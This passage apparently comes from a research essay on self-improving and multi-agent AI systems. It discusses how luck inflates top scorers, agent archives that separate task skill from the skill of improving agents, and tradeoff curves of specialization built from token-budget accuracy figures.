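Luck can also create an apparent mismatch. Suppose 20 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks. The top scorer will get about 62% on average. If its descendants are as good as it is, they will average 50%, and performance will appear to have declined. Testing the parent again on new tasks would remove this effect.

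Later systems more clearly separate the ability to do tasks from the ability to improve agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes a comparison in which the part that makes improvements stays fixed while the rest of the system evolves. This can show whether getting better at improving agents adds anything beyond getting better at tasks, but not whether one ability limits the other. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents from different lineages on the same tasks to find traits worth passing on.

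If the agent with the best score is not the one with the best descendants, a division of labor could be useful even without a tradeoff. A developer could assign users' tasks to the first agent and have the second build the next version. This would be another case of members that differ from the start. The archives described here don't pool agents' contributions in this way, because they evaluate agents or lineages, not teams of workers and breeders.

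### Pieces of a tradeoff curve

The experiments have measured congestion, coordination overhead, failures of pooling, differences between models and some interference, but none traced a whole tradeoff curve. Tran and Kiela's single-agent results give one part of such a curve, the returns on effort in a single job. Doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 thinking tokens raised accuracy from 39.0% to 41.8%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. Raising the limit to 10,000 added less than one percentage point more.

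If each of two jobs consists of one such question, these returns make the tradeoff strongly concave. With 1,000 tokens, a generalist that spends 500 on each question averages 39.0%. A specialist that spends all 1,000 on one question scores 41.8% on it and nothing on the other, an average of 20.9%. But agents often stopped before reaching their token limits, so the returns flatten partly because some tokens went unused. The calculation also applies only when questions are scarce, as in the earlier example.

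Li's lists of skills provide another piece of the tradeoff curve, the loss from knowing more than one job, which suggests convexity. The two pieces come from different models and tasks, so combining them wouldn't give a real agent's curve. Researchers could trace one by extending the even-split test described earlier to at least two other divisions of the same agent's budget. This could reveal a curve that bends both ways.
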